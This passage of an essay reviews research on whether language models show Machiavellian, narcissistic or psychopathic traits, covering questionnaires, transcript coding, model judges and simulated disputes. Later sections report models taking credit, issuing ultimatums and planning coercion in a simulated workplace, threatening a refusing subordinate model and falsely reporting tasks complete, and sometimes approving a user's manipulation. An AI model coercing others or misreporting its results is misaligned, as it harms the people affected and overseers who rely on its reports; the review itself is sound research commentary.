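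That research concerns the Big Five, and so does the best evidence in favour of testing models this way. In a 2023 preprint, *Personality traits in large language models*, Safdari, Serapio-García and colleagues ran the checks a psychologist would run on a new test, using several of Google's PaLM models. They checked whether answers to the items of one scale were consistent, whether two tests of the same trait gave similar results and tests of different traits gave different ones, and whether the scores related to anything outside the test. According to the summary by Bodroža and colleagues, the Flan-PaLM models, which Google had trained to follow instructions, met these standards better the larger they were. The plain PaLM model with 62 billion weights did poorly and a Flan-PaLM of the same size did better, so training to follow instructions seems to matter as well as scale. Tosato and colleagues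 describe the reliability in that study as comparable to that of human assessments, but only for specific prompt configurations.

This defence makes it hard to dismiss questionnaires altogether, because it shows that a model's answers can, under controlled conditions, have the orderly structure that justifies a trait score. Fedorinina and colleagues similarly found that answers to a Big Five questionnaire were internally consistent and hardly changed between runs, although their models had all the statements and their own earlier answers in their context at once.

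Extending the defence to the SD3 would take more work. The three dark traits overlap even in people, so only a good test could tell them apart in a model. Psychopathy scores are near the bottom of the scale, which leaves little variation in which to find a pattern. The Machiavellianism scale has no reversed statements, so it can't show whether a model would agree with both a statement and its opposite. Tosato and colleagues state that the questionnaires they used, including the SD3, lack formal validation for language models. For aggression, the most important gap is the lack of evidence that the scores predict how a model behaves. Bodroža and colleagues called for future studies to test this, and Fedorinina and colleagues described checks against actual behaviour as outside the scope of their study.

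## How a personality label is read off a transcript

Questionnaire scores are doubtful evidence of how a model will behave in an argument, so many researchers simulate an argument and study the transcript. To infer a personality trait from the insults and threats in it, a researcher has to decide what to count, who or what should do the counting, and how to combine the results. These decisions can affect the label as much as the text does.

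### Coding a quarrel

A researcher can code each turn of a conversation separately or rate the conversation as a whole. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), annotators did both, rating 54 conversations from 1 to 10 for overall consistency and collaborativeness and searching 1,080 turns for ten kinds of inconsistent or uncooperative behaviour.

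A single rating of the whole transcript is quick and can capture a pattern that builds up slowly. But it doesn't record whether a threat came before or after an insult, which a researcher needs to know to tell reactive from proactive aggression. Coding each turn separately keeps the order but can exaggerate the amount of evidence. Each turn depends on the ones before it, so forty hostile turns from two conversations are closer to two independent observations than to forty.

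A code is a label with a written definition. Codes for hostile dialogue might include insult, threat, blame, flattery, deception and indifference to harm. For each act, the coder also notes the trigger (what the other speaker had just done) and the apparent aim.

In an invented example, a language model writes the lines of Marcus, an analyst, and a fixed script supplies those of his colleague Dana. Both have applied for the same promotion.

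| What Dana has just done | Marcus's reply | Acts | Apparent aim | Trait it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed out an error in his report | "I built this reporting system. I don't take corrections from someone who has been here eight months." | Insult | Defend his standing | Narcissism |
| Threatened to tell their manager | "Go ahead. I'll make every day here miserable for you, and I don't care if we both get fired." | Threat, indifference to harm | Retaliate at any cost | Psychopathy |
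| Dropped the complaint and wished him luck | "You're the best analyst we have. It would be a shame if the boss heard about your missed deadlines. Withdraw, and he won't." | Flattery, threat | Win the promotion | Machiavellianism |
| Called him second-rate and refused to withdraw | "When I'm finished, nobody here will want to work with you." | Threat | Unclear | All three |

In his last reply, Marcus could be defending his pride, retaliating or getting rid of a rival. Careful reading can't settle which, because Dana's message gave him all three reasons at once. The researcher would have to run the scene many more times, leaving out the promotion in some runs and the insult in others. If the threats mostly disappeared without the promotion, the Machiavellian reading would look more plausible than the other two.

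The researcher then turns the codes into a profile. One rule assigns each kind of act to a trait, so that insults count towards narcissism, threats and indifference to harm towards psychopathy, and flattery and deception towards Machiavellianism. Under this rule, three of the four replies count towards psychopathy and only one towards each of the other traits, so Marcus's lines look psychopathic. A rule based on trigger and aim gives the last column of the table, where each trait gets one clear reply and none stands out. Because both rules are defensible but produce different profiles, a researcher who picks the rule after reading the transcripts can get almost any label.

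The profile also needs a baseline. All four replies were hostile, but Dana's script includes a threat and an insult, and many writers would have made Marcus hostile too, so the profile may describe the script more than the model. To check this, the researcher could give the same script to other models or to people, or give the same model a friendly version of the scene.

### Human coders and Cohen's kappa

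People are good at recognising polite threats, and most would spot the blackmail in Marcus's third reply. When they err, they typically apply the same code with different thresholds. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three researchers judged whether 24 texts from language models showed each of five undesirable patterns. They agreed fairly well on tone policing but poorly on sycophancy, or excessive agreeableness. All three often noticed agreeable behaviour but disagreed about how much was excessive.

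The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two coders give the same answer. It can mislead, because coders who rarely use a code will agree on most cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Bodroža and colleagues used a weighted form of it to compare a model's questionnaire answers given five days apart.

Suppose two coders read 100 replies and mark whether each contains a threat.

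| | Coder B: threat | Coder B: no threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: threat | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: no threat | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 replies, or 0.85. Coder A marks a threat in 30% of replies and Coder B in 25%. If their choices were unrelated, they would both mark a threat in 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of cases and both mark none in 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, which gives a chance agreement of 0.60. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

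κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625

Landis and Koch proposed a scale in 1977 on which values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, though the cutoffs are only a convention.

If the same coders look for indifference to harm, which is much rarer, both might mark it in 3 replies, Coder A alone in 7, Coder B alone in 8, and neither in 82. They still agree on 85 replies, but chance agreement is now 0.812 and kappa falls to 0.20. The 85% agreement comes mostly from replies that neither coder marked, and the replies they did mark were mostly different.

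Kappa can be low when a code applies to nearly every text. This partly explains why sycophancy had a kappa of only 0.111 in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, compared with 0.630 for tone policing. (The paper had three coders, so it used Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for larger groups.) Kappa also becomes unstable when a code is rare, since one or two changed answers can shift it a lot. Openly callous replies may well be rare in a polite chatbot's output, so the codes for psychopathy are likely to have this problem.

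### Dictionaries and classifiers

Human coding is slow, and a study of many models can produce more dialogue than anyone has time to read. The oldest automatic method is a word-count dictionary. The best-known dictionary, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), sorts words into categories such as anger or certainty and reports how much of a text falls into each. This method is fast and gives the same result every time, but it ignores context. Marcus's fourth reply contains no swear words or obviously angry words, so a dictionary would probably rate it as harmless, while "I killed it in that damn interview" would score as much more aggressive.

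A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Google's Perspective API, for instance, gives a comment scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity, insults, threats and other kinds of hostility. It can take account of how words combine, but it also picks up patterns specific to its training data. Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, note that its scores are subjective and have known cultural biases. A classifier trained on hostile internet comments may also be poor at detecting blackmail written in formal office prose.

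A classifier's accuracy measures how often it agrees with the labels. If the labels record whether a post sounded narcissistic to a reader, even a perfect classifier has only learned what sounds narcissistic. Aladağ et al. (2026) consider automated analysis of online posts a promising way to identify traits of narcissistic personality disorder, a clinical diagnosis, but want it used only for research, not for public-facing diagnosis.

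### Language models as judges

Many researchers now label transcripts with a model judge, a second language model that scores the first one's text. The judge receives the transcript and the definitions of the codes, and returns a label for each turn or conversation. It handles context much better than a dictionary and needs no training examples. Several research groups have compared its labels with those assigned by people.

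In *Lies We Can See* (2026), people and a model judge coded 48 logs of simulated social interactions for 23 kinds of act, covering deception in words and actions. *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (2026) examined 228 fraud reports for manipulation techniques. Coders in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) decided whether chatbot responses broke particular rules of good conduct. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. *The Company You Keep* (2026), the closest of these to the present subject, used a judge to classify how models responded to users who displayed dark triad traits.

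| Study | Kappa between people | Kappa between model judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| *Lies We Can See* | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* | – | 0.56 to 0.75 |
| *The Company You Keep* | – | 0.77 |

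The model judge agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other in the three studies that measured both. A good model judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human coder for marking insults, lies or broken rules.

Average agreement can hide low agreement on single criteria, though. In the psychosis study, kappa for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the judge and the criterion. A study of Machiavellian behaviour has to tell manipulation from innocent behaviour, which may be one of the harder judgments to make. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), three model judges scored 200 records of agents navigating a simulated New York, where some agents tried to mislead others. The judges agreed much less on how far an agent had fallen for manipulation than on how well it had kept to its goal, because a subtle attempt to mislead looks much like an innocent detour.

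Validation studies can also leave out the ambiguous cases. For *The Company You Keep*, three people coded 55 responses, and the researchers dropped the three that each person coded differently. The judge matched the majority on 43 of the remaining 52 (82.7%). Dropping those three was sensible because they had no majority answer to match, but replies like Marcus's fourth are the most likely to make coders disagree, and they matter most for distinguishing the three traits. None of these five comparisons tested whether a judge can tell a narcissistic threat from a psychopathic one.

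Some studies report no human check. In an informal study posted on the forum LessWrong, Osterbur had three model judges score more than 50 models on aggression, grandiosity, transgression and tribalism, which he grouped as disinhibition. Models whose writing scored as more "sophisticated" also scored as more disinhibited, with correlations of .46 to .72. The same judges scored both qualities, so if they gave vivid, confident prose high marks on everything, that alone would produce some of the correlation. The post doesn't include a comparison with human coders, which would show how much.

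Even a high kappa shows only that model judges and human coders read the text in the same way. The models learned what a narcissist is supposed to sound like from human writing, and the coders learned it from much the same culture, so they could agree that Marcus's first reply is narcissistic and still be wrong about what he, or the model behind him, would do next.

### What people's posts reveal about their traits

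With people, researchers can test this reading directly by comparing what someone writes with that person's questionnaire scores. Two recent studies did this for dark traits, and the headlines about them conflict.

Leberecht, Nedderhoff and colleagues published the more optimistic study in the *Journal of Research in Personality*. According to StudyFinds' *AI Can Tell If You’re a Psychopath or Narcissist* (2026), they used the 15 most recent Facebook updates of 266 people, who had also taken a questionnaire for each trait. They tested seven statistical methods for predicting the questionnaire scores from 144 features, including word categories, emotional tone, age and gender. Random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, was the most accurate for all three traits and clearly outperformed the other methods in 15 of 18 comparisons.

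The ranking compares the typical size of each method's prediction errors, which StudyFinds notes are meaningful only relative to each other, so it doesn't show that any method is accurate. StudyFinds doesn't report a comparison with a program that ignores the posts and guesses the average score for everyone. If random forest barely beat that program, the posts would reveal almost nothing about people's scores.

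Some of the predictive power came from age and gender rather than the writing. They mattered most for Machiavellianism and about as much as word choice for narcissism. Only predictions of psychopathy depended almost entirely on language, including swearing and words about perception and action.

Garcia and Sikström had already concluded in *The Dark Side of Facebook* (2014) that the dark triad shows in people's status updates. Leberecht and colleagues reused other researchers' data, and both studies started with 304 people, so the newer study may be a reanalysis of the same posts rather than independent support.

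Cerulli and colleagues collected much richer data from Reddit. They recruited 114 people who gave access to their accounts, which contained 56,892 comments, an average of about 500 each. The participants filled in the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which divides dark traits differently from the SD3, with scales for successful psychopathy (a calculating mix of psychopathy and Machiavellianism), grandiose entitlement, entitlement rage and sadistic cruelty. The researchers scored every comment with the Perspective API and compared each person's median toxicity with their trait scores.

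After Cerulli and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no dark trait had a statistically significant correlation with toxicity, LIWC's word categories, or specific kinds of hostility such as threats and insults. The correction matters because anyone who tests dozens of correlations will find a few that look significant by chance. According to the abstract of one version of the paper, sadistic and psychopathic tendencies were the most strongly associated with toxic language, but those associations were not significant after the correction.

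The toxicity scores correlated with participants' own reports of how often they posted uncivil comments and how often they were targets of them. The measure was therefore sensitive enough to detect real differences in behaviour, though it did not detect differences in dark traits. The correlation with being targeted also suggests that people's hostility online depends partly on the hostility they meet, which is a good reason to code triggers.

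The study had an 80% chance of detecting correlations of about .31 to .34 and could easily have missed weaker ones, so it does not rule out an effect of dark traits on what people post. Successful psychopathy did correlate at .34 with participants' own reports of posting uncivil comments, so it predicted these reports better than it predicted the comments themselves.

Cerulli and colleagues also tested a method similar to what researchers do with transcripts. They scored the Reddit comments using Borghi and Ratcharak's formulas, which combine LIWC categories into a score for each of the three dark traits. Psychopathy scores correlated at −.03 with successful psychopathy, narcissism scores at −.04 with grandiose entitlement, and Machiavellianism scores at .18 with successful psychopathy. None of these correlations was significant after correction. Some of the mismatch may come from differing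 definitions, since the psychopathy formula is designed to detect a more impulsive kind of psychopathy than the questionnaire measures.

Entwistle (2026) is more hopeful, and argues in *How the words people use reveal hidden patterns of personality dysfunction* that everyday word choice can reveal personality dysfunction, often sooner than one might expect. This is compatible with the more skeptical view if the links between word choice and personality are real but small. Cerulli and colleagues cite work by Holtzman and colleagues in which most correlations between word categories and narcissism were below .10. An effect of that size can be detected in a large sample and still be useless for judging one person.

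Language models use more than isolated words, and they do somewhat better on ordinary personality traits. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), the Big Five scores that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred from users' Facebook updates correlated at .29 on average with their actual scores. If a newer model inferred dark traits equally well, someone whose posts it rated two standard deviations darker than average would be expected to score only 0.58 standard deviations above average on the trait itself, or about a third of a point on the SD3's five-point scale.

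### From human authors to models

A classifier trained on people's writing can by itself show only that a model's text resembles text by people who score high on a dark trait, not that the model has the trait. Hostile text is weak evidence of such a trait even in people, and a model can also produce it for other reasons, such as a script that calls for an angry colleague.

A researcher can run the same quarrel with a model a thousand times, which nobody can do with a person, and so measure precisely how the model typically responds, including how often it threatens people. More transcripts would not show why it makes those threats. A shortage of text was also not the main difficulty in the Reddit study, which had hundreds of comments from each participant.

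Researchers also lack a reliable measure to check the classifier against when it labels a language model. For people, they can compare its output with a questionnaire that has some record of predicting behaviour. A model's questionnaire scores are in doubt, so agreement between the two might only mean that both depend on the same style of writing. The better check is whether the label predicts what the model writes in a new scene, such as one where the promotion has already gone to someone else.

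## How models behave in simulated arguments, negotiations and workplaces

Researchers have measured how far a model returns an opponent's insults, how angry it sounds in a dispute, whether it threatens another model that refuses to work, and whether it approves of a user's bad behaviour. No study yet seems to have collected aggressive replies from models without an assigned dark personality and classified each model's replies as Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic. The existing results are still relevant to these labels, because each trait implies something about when hostility should appear and stop.

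In several of the studies, the model writes the lines of an angry driver, a dissatisfied customer or a manager. Hostility may fit the scene even though nobody told the model to be cruel. Much of this behaviour is therefore not strictly the model's default, meaning what it does when nobody has assigned it a personality.

### ChatGPT in five parking disputes

In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, the linguists Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) tested whether ChatGPT returns hostility the way people do. They took five real arguments over parking spaces from YouTube videos and gave ChatGPT 4.0 the transcripts one turn at a time. At each step, they showed it the real argument so far and asked for "the most plausible response" by one named speaker to another. They then asked ChatGPT to explain its choice and moved on to the next turn of the real argument.

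ChatGPT's opponent therefore never reacted to what it wrote. If it wrote a soothing line, the real driver still shouted in the next turn. Tantucci and Culpeper say they asked ChatGPT to respond to the turns and not to reproduce the conversations, but asking for the most plausible words of speaker C means asking it to write a character. When speaker C is a furious man in a car park, a courteous reply may be a poor prediction. ChatGPT sometimes asked for confirmation that the material belonged to an academic project and wasn't meant to cause harm.

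The researchers scored each turn with a formula:

impoliteness = 2 × (impolite formulas) + (impolite words) + (1 if it targets "you") + (length)

An impolite formula is a conventional pattern such as "you [insult]". Length is the word count expressed in standard deviations from the average, so a very short turn loses points. Before the adjustment for length, "idiot" scores 3 and "you fucking idiot" scores 5. Implied insults, including most sarcasm, don't add to the score because the researchers coded them separately.

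| Estimate per turn | People | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Impoliteness score | 1.57 | 1.04 |
| Impolite words | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Chance of an implied insult | 9% | 27% |

On average, ChatGPT was 0.53 points less impolite than the people whose lines it replaced. The true gap probably lies between 0.08 and 0.97 points (the 95% credible interval), so it could be small or fairly large.

Some of the gap comes from the formula, which gives no points for sarcasm. In one dispute, a driver asked another man how he would like his glasses "splattered all over your face". The man told him to fuck off and called him a cunt. ChatGPT's line for the same man was "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?" That is plainly hostile, but it contains no swear word. Tantucci and Culpeper treat such lines as a milder form of retaliation, and they found that less impolite replies tended to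 follow them. They also mention a small earlier study by Culpeper in which people rated unconventional impoliteness as worse than conventional impoliteness, other things being equal. ChatGPT may therefore have been less hostile than the drivers, or it may have been about as hostile but less crude.

Tantucci and Culpeper also report that ChatGPT's turns matched the impoliteness of the preceding turns about as closely as people's did. The estimated difference was only 0.10 points, but the interval runs from −0.44 to 0.65, so there could be a real difference in either direction. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the first one. If ChatGPT's replies scored half a point lower than human replies to the same turns, they should also have fallen half a point further below those turns. One possible explanation is that the calculation compared ChatGPT's lines with its own earlier lines. It would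 then measure how steadily ChatGPT's hostility changed and provide little evidence of how well it matched an opponent's.

### How the hostility built up

ChatGPT's impoliteness score rose by about 0.08 points per turn during the disputes, or a little more than one point over fifteen turns, with an interval of 0.15 to 2.1 points. The lines quoted in the news, "you speccy little gobshite" and "I swear I'll key your fucking car", appeared as the score rose.

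Developers train a chatbot to avoid abuse, but they also build it to fit its output to the conversation so far. Tantucci and Culpeper attribute the rise to a conflict between these two aims. They claim that enough hostility in the conversation can override the training against abuse. They call this the AI moral dilemma and doubt that it has a clear solution.

The experiment can't rule out a more ordinary explanation, that ChatGPT is simply predicting each next line well. Impoliteness in such disputes tends to rise from turn to turn among people too, so good prediction would produce the same upward slope without anything in the model being worn down. The researchers could test this by giving ChatGPT one of the later, nastier turns with no history, and then the same turn after a long and friendly conversation. If both replies were as rude as the one in the original dispute, the history would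 not be causing the rudeness.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had language models simulate the discussion among players in a wargame before choosing military actions. The length of the simulated discussion changed how aggressive the choices were, so a hostility score from a five-turn quarrel may be a bad guide to how the same model behaves in a fifty-turn one.

ChatGPT exceeded the human level only in particular turns. The clearest case is in the dispute with the threat about the glasses, when a woman in another car joined in. She said "Excuse me" and then "Could you move please?", but ChatGPT's lines for her began "Jesus, get a grip — it's a parking space, not a war zone" and went on to tell the man that he didn't own the car park. In its explanation, ChatGPT described her as a bystander stepping in to calm things down. After reading a page of threats and swearing,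 it seems to have guessed wrongly how a stranger would behave.

The publicity made stronger claims than the averages support. Lancaster University's press release, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, said that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". Euronews (2026) more carefully explained that the researchers had asked for the most plausible response, though it too led with the insults. Revenge is a response to being wronged, but the insults in these transcripts were aimed at people, not at the AI systems.

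Uppsala University's *Can ChatGPT recognize impoliteness?* (2026) notes that the Guardian also covered the study and quoted Marta Andersson and Dan McIntyre, who have published their own research on ChatGPT and impoliteness. The study tested one version of ChatGPT on five quarrels about parking, using a prompt that few users would type. It shows that safety training did not stop ChatGPT from writing threats in that setting, but it can't show what ChatGPT would write to a user who insulted it directly.

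### Does mirroring fit any of the three traits?

Most people return an opponent's hostility. Tantucci and Culpeper start from a principle they proposed in 2021, that people in conversation feel pressure to match the politeness or impoliteness they receive. Returning hostility is reactive aggression, so it may look like a sign of narcissism or psychopathy, but a tendency that nearly everyone shares can't be used to distinguish personalities. Identifying a trait requires finding differences between respondents who face the same provocation.

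In the noise-blast experiment by Jones and Paulhus, students generally retaliated, and psychopathy predicted who retaliated most. By that standard, a psychopathic model would retaliate more strongly than other models, or more strongly than people, after the same attack. In the parking disputes, ChatGPT scored lower than people on average, at least on the measure that excludes sarcasm.

A model that fits the narcissistic profile should react much more strongly to a slight on its competence or standing than to a blunt demand to move the car. Real quarrels mix the two, often in the same sentence, so the parking transcripts can't separate their effects. It is also unclear whose standing is at stake, because the insult is aimed at the driver and ChatGPT is writing the driver's reply.

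Machiavellianism fits worst of the three profiles. ChatGPT had nothing to gain from a sharper line, and the experiment didn't vary what the characters could gain. Some of ChatGPT's explanations read like tactics, such as its comment on the "tough guy" line that mockery would invite the disapproval of third parties. That comment is weak evidence of a strategy because ChatGPT produced it afterwards, on request. Retaliation also isn't always calculated. Economists quoted by Tantucci and Culpeper use "strong reciprocator" for a person who will pay to punish unkindness with no prospect of getting anything back, and they don't regard such people as antisocial.

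A better test would count how often a model starts a fight separately from how often it answers one. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, define ratios that do this. They classify every turn of a dispute as competitive or non-competitive, and then calculate:

competitive reciprocity = competitive replies to competitive turns / the partner's competitive turns

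escalation = competitive replies to non-competitive turns / the partner's non-competitive turns

Suppose an opponent makes 10 competitive moves and 20 other moves. A model that responds competitively to 7 of the competitive moves and 1 of the others has a reciprocity of 70% and an escalation ratio of 5%, so it mostly mirrors its opponent. A second model with the same reciprocity that responds competitively to 10 of the other moves has an escalation ratio of 50%. The two models would look identical in a study where the opponent was hostile throughout, as was more or less the case in the parking disputes.

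The competitive category is broader than aggression, however, because it includes appeals to rules and fairness as well as threats. For example, "I'm entitled to a refund" counts as competitive. A high escalation ratio would also only show that a model tends to escalate disputes. Calling the model Machiavellian would require further evidence that it does so when it has something to gain.

### Two models argue over a refund

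A conversation in which both sides can react to each other is closer to a real dispute. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, compared 248 such conversations between people with conversations between models. The human dialogues come from KODIS, a collection in which crowd workers play a buyer and a seller. The buyer has ordered a jersey online for a sick nephew, the order has gone wrong, and each side blames the other. They argue about a refund, a negative review and an apology until one accepts an offer or walks away.

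The researchers ran 250 dialogues for each of four models, with the same model playing both parts. Each copy received a Big Five personality profile, sampled to match the spread of personalities among the human participants. None received a Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic profile. Each copy also received its own priorities and bargained harder for the issues it valued more.

To measure anger, the researchers ran every turn through a trained classifier that estimates how angry the words sound, plotted the scores over the conversation, and took the area under the curve. To measure strategy, they sorted turns by whether the speaker appealed to interests ("I need this by Friday"), to rights, or to power, which includes threats. The last column below shows how much further a model's mix of strategies is from a person's than two people's mixes usually are from each other. A value of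 0 would mean that the model was no further from people than they are from one another.

| Speakers | Anger over the dialogue | Gap from human strategy mix |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.286 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.469 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.472 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.498 | 0.102 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.653 | 0.018 |

(The anger figures for the models are the human average plus the gap that Kwon and colleagues report for each.)

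All four models sounded angrier than people, and Claude sounded more than twice as angry. Kwon and colleagues found this surprising because the models are known for being agreeable. It is much less surprising given the script, which includes a sick child and two parties with strong negative feelings towards each other. The people were acting too, and a crowd worker with no real jersey at stake may not put much effort into sounding furious. A model given the same description can express full anger in every turn without effort. That is a guess, but it would explain why the parking disputes gave the opposite result, since the people there really were angry and ChatGPT was milder than they were.

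Claude's results are the most useful for assessing the three labels. Claude sounded the angriest but almost never walked away from a negotiation, and its mix of strategies was by far the closest to the human one. Gemini sounded much less angry but walked away from 53% of its negotiations. Which of the two seems more hostile therefore depends on whether they are judged by tone, which would single out Claude, or by how often they broke off talks, which would single out Gemini.

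The models' anger also followed a more uniform course than people's. Some human pairs stayed calm, some lost their tempers early and others late, while pairs of the same model tended to follow similar paths, even though the researchers had given them different personalities. Of the four models, GPT-4.1 varied most and came closest to the human pattern. If conversations between very different characters become angry in much the same way, the anger probably depends more on the script and the model than on the characters.

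Kwon and colleagues also measured entrainment, the tendency of two speakers to adapt their language to each other. The models' averages differed from the human average of 0.311 by only 0.004 to 0.014, though the differences were statistically significant. Pairs of models adapted to each other's language almost exactly as much as pairs of people did, which is another reason to treat mirroring as normal conversation.

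### Which traits predicted the outcome

The same group's 2026 study used the jersey dispute to test whether a personality description predicts the same behaviour in a model as in a person. Each model received fifteen adjectives, three for each Big Five trait, strengthened with "very" or weakened with "a bit". GPT-4o mini played 500 disputes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash played 250 each. The researchers used regression to test which traits predicted a speaker's final score (how much the speaker got of what it wanted), whether it accepted an offer, and whether it stayed in the negotiation.

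The table lists the speaker's own traits that had a significant effect.

| Speakers | Final score | Accepting an offer | Staying in the negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | None | Neuroticism lowers it | None |
| GPT-4o mini | Extraversion raises it, agreeableness lowers it | None | Openness lowers it |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Agreeableness lowers it | Extraversion lowers it | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Agreeableness lowers it, conscientiousness and openness raise it | None | Neuroticism lowers it |

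No model reproduced the human pattern. In people, only neuroticism mattered for these outcomes, and each additional unit of it lowered the odds of accepting an offer by about 23%. In the models, the strongest and most consistent effect was that agreeable characters got less. The three dark traits shared low agreeableness in the original study by Paulhus and Williams, so anyone who relied on these simulations would conclude that a somewhat darker personality is an advantage in a dispute, a conclusion the human data do not support.

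One reason may be that the models act out a familiar story in which nice people lose out. Another may be the study's design. Kwon and colleagues made the apology more important to agreeable models, because they had found that link in people, but assigned the importance of the other issues at random. The score depends on how much a speaker values each issue, so agreeableness changed the models' goals as well as how they bargained.

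Some of the smaller entries in the table are probably noise. Ten personality scores (five for each party), three outcomes and four groups of speakers make 120 tests, and about six would be significant by chance even if personality had no effect. The agreeableness results are far too strong to be explained this way, but chance could explain the human result for neuroticism (p = .026). Kwon and colleagues also found that people were more likely to accept an offer from a neurotic partner, and suggested that they might be appeasing someone volatile. The reason could also be more mechanical. A dispute ends when one side accepts, so if neurotic people accept less often, their partners will accept more often.

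These results are fairly discouraging for the dark triad. The researchers matched the scenario and the spread of personalities to the human data, but the same Big Five trait word still predicted different behaviour in models and in people. On the broader measures of strategy, Claude and Gemini came closer to people than GPT-4o mini did. Because the Big Five are better established than the three dark traits, "narcissistic" seems unlikely to predict behaviour more consistently across models and people than "agreeable" did, though nobody has run this comparison with it.

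### Credit, coalitions and ultimatums at work

Only one of these studies uses the dark triad to classify the conduct of models without assigned personalities. *Dark Triad and Seven Deadly Sins*, listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, places several models in a simulated workplace. In its first experiment, models took credit for others' work, formed coalitions and issued ultimatums without being told to coerce anyone. The paper maps these patterns onto narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and attributes them to training data in which such conduct is common in office life.

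Explaining the behavior as imitation of training data conflicts with labeling it a dark trait. If the average office worker in the training data takes credit, a model that does the same is imitating an average worker, whereas a dark trait is supposed to set some people apart from the average. Matching behaviors to traits is also ambiguous, as it was with Marcus's threats in the invented promotion dispute. A coalition can serve a calculated plan, a wounded ego or an ordinary wish for support, and an ultimatum fits all three traits until someone varies what the speaker stands to gain.

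The second experiment is more informative. In it, the same model refused to coerce anyone when the prompt stressed ethics, and produced complete plans for coercion when the prompt was deferential. A defender of the labels could reply that people change with the situation too. The narcissistic students in the noise-blast experiment were not especially aggressive until someone insulted their essay, yet narcissism is still considered a trait. The reply is reasonable up to a point, since a trait can consist of a reliable response to a particular trigger.

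But the trigger has to match the trait, such as a slight for narcissism or a chance of gain for Machiavellianism. A switch from refusal to full cooperation under a more deferential prompt fits neither. It looks more like an employee going along with whatever the people in charge seem to want, which can do great harm but isn't one of the three traits. The paper proposes testing models for "judgment persistence", which seems more useful to know about a model than its place in the dark triad. It also reports preliminary evidence that the depth of a model's reasoning mode affects these failures.

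A third experiment looked for bad workplace behaviour that the dark triad misses. It covered hoarding resources, which the paper classes as gluttony, and free-riding on others' work, which it classes as sloth. Adding the seven deadly sins to the three dark traits covers more kinds of bad behaviour at work, but it also makes it easier to find a label for almost anything a model does.

Manager Coercion Bench, a test described on the Effective Altruism Forum in *coercion and deception in ai to ai management*, puts a model in charge of a subordinate model that refuses to do a task. It measures whether the manager resorts to threats and whether it then lies about the result. Anthropic's models did neither. All the models from other developers escalated to threats, and Grok and Gemini also claimed that the task was complete when it wasn't.

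This is as close as any of these studies comes to Machiavellian aggression. The subordinate has refused an instruction but hasn't insulted anyone, the threat serves a goal, and a false report of success protects the manager from the consequences of failure. The study lacks a version in which the threat couldn't help, for instance because another worker has already finished the task. If the manager still made threats in that version, they would look more like an imitation of a stereotypical bad boss than a way to achieve a goal.

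When the test described the two models as manager and subordinate instead of equals, all the models from outside Anthropic showed high levels of coercion. This description also made models more likely to show awareness that they were in a test, which makes the result harder to interpret. A model that recognises a test of bossy behaviour may be writing the bossy manager it thinks the scene requires. The difference between developers is harder to explain this way, since all the models faced the same scene, and it shows that models differ in how readily they threaten a subordinate. A trait label would be justified only if the same models would also threaten a rival or a customer, which this result doesn't establish.

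### Approving of a user's aggression

A chatbot can also encourage aggression without being aggressive to anyone. *The Company You Keep* tested this with 192 messages in which a user describes something they have done and asks for approval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the messages from statements in the SD3, and the researchers then edited them by hand. The messages cover 64 situations in families, friendships, romances, workplaces and public life, each in a mild, a medium and a serious version. In one example, the user has told two friends that each was complaining about the other, and asks whether friendship sometimes requires such tactics.

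The models were not assigned a role here, so their replies are entirely default behaviour. About 90% of the replies corrected the user, 5% were ambivalent, 4% reinforced the behaviour and under 1% refused to answer. Of the two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never reinforced the behaviour, and GPT-5 did so only for Machiavellian messages, at a rate of 1.64%. The two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-Next, reinforced it in about 3% to 15% of cases, depending on the trait, and the highest rate was Qwen's 14.75% for Machiavellian messages. These percentages are based on small counts, and GPT-5's 1.64% is a single reply out of about sixty.

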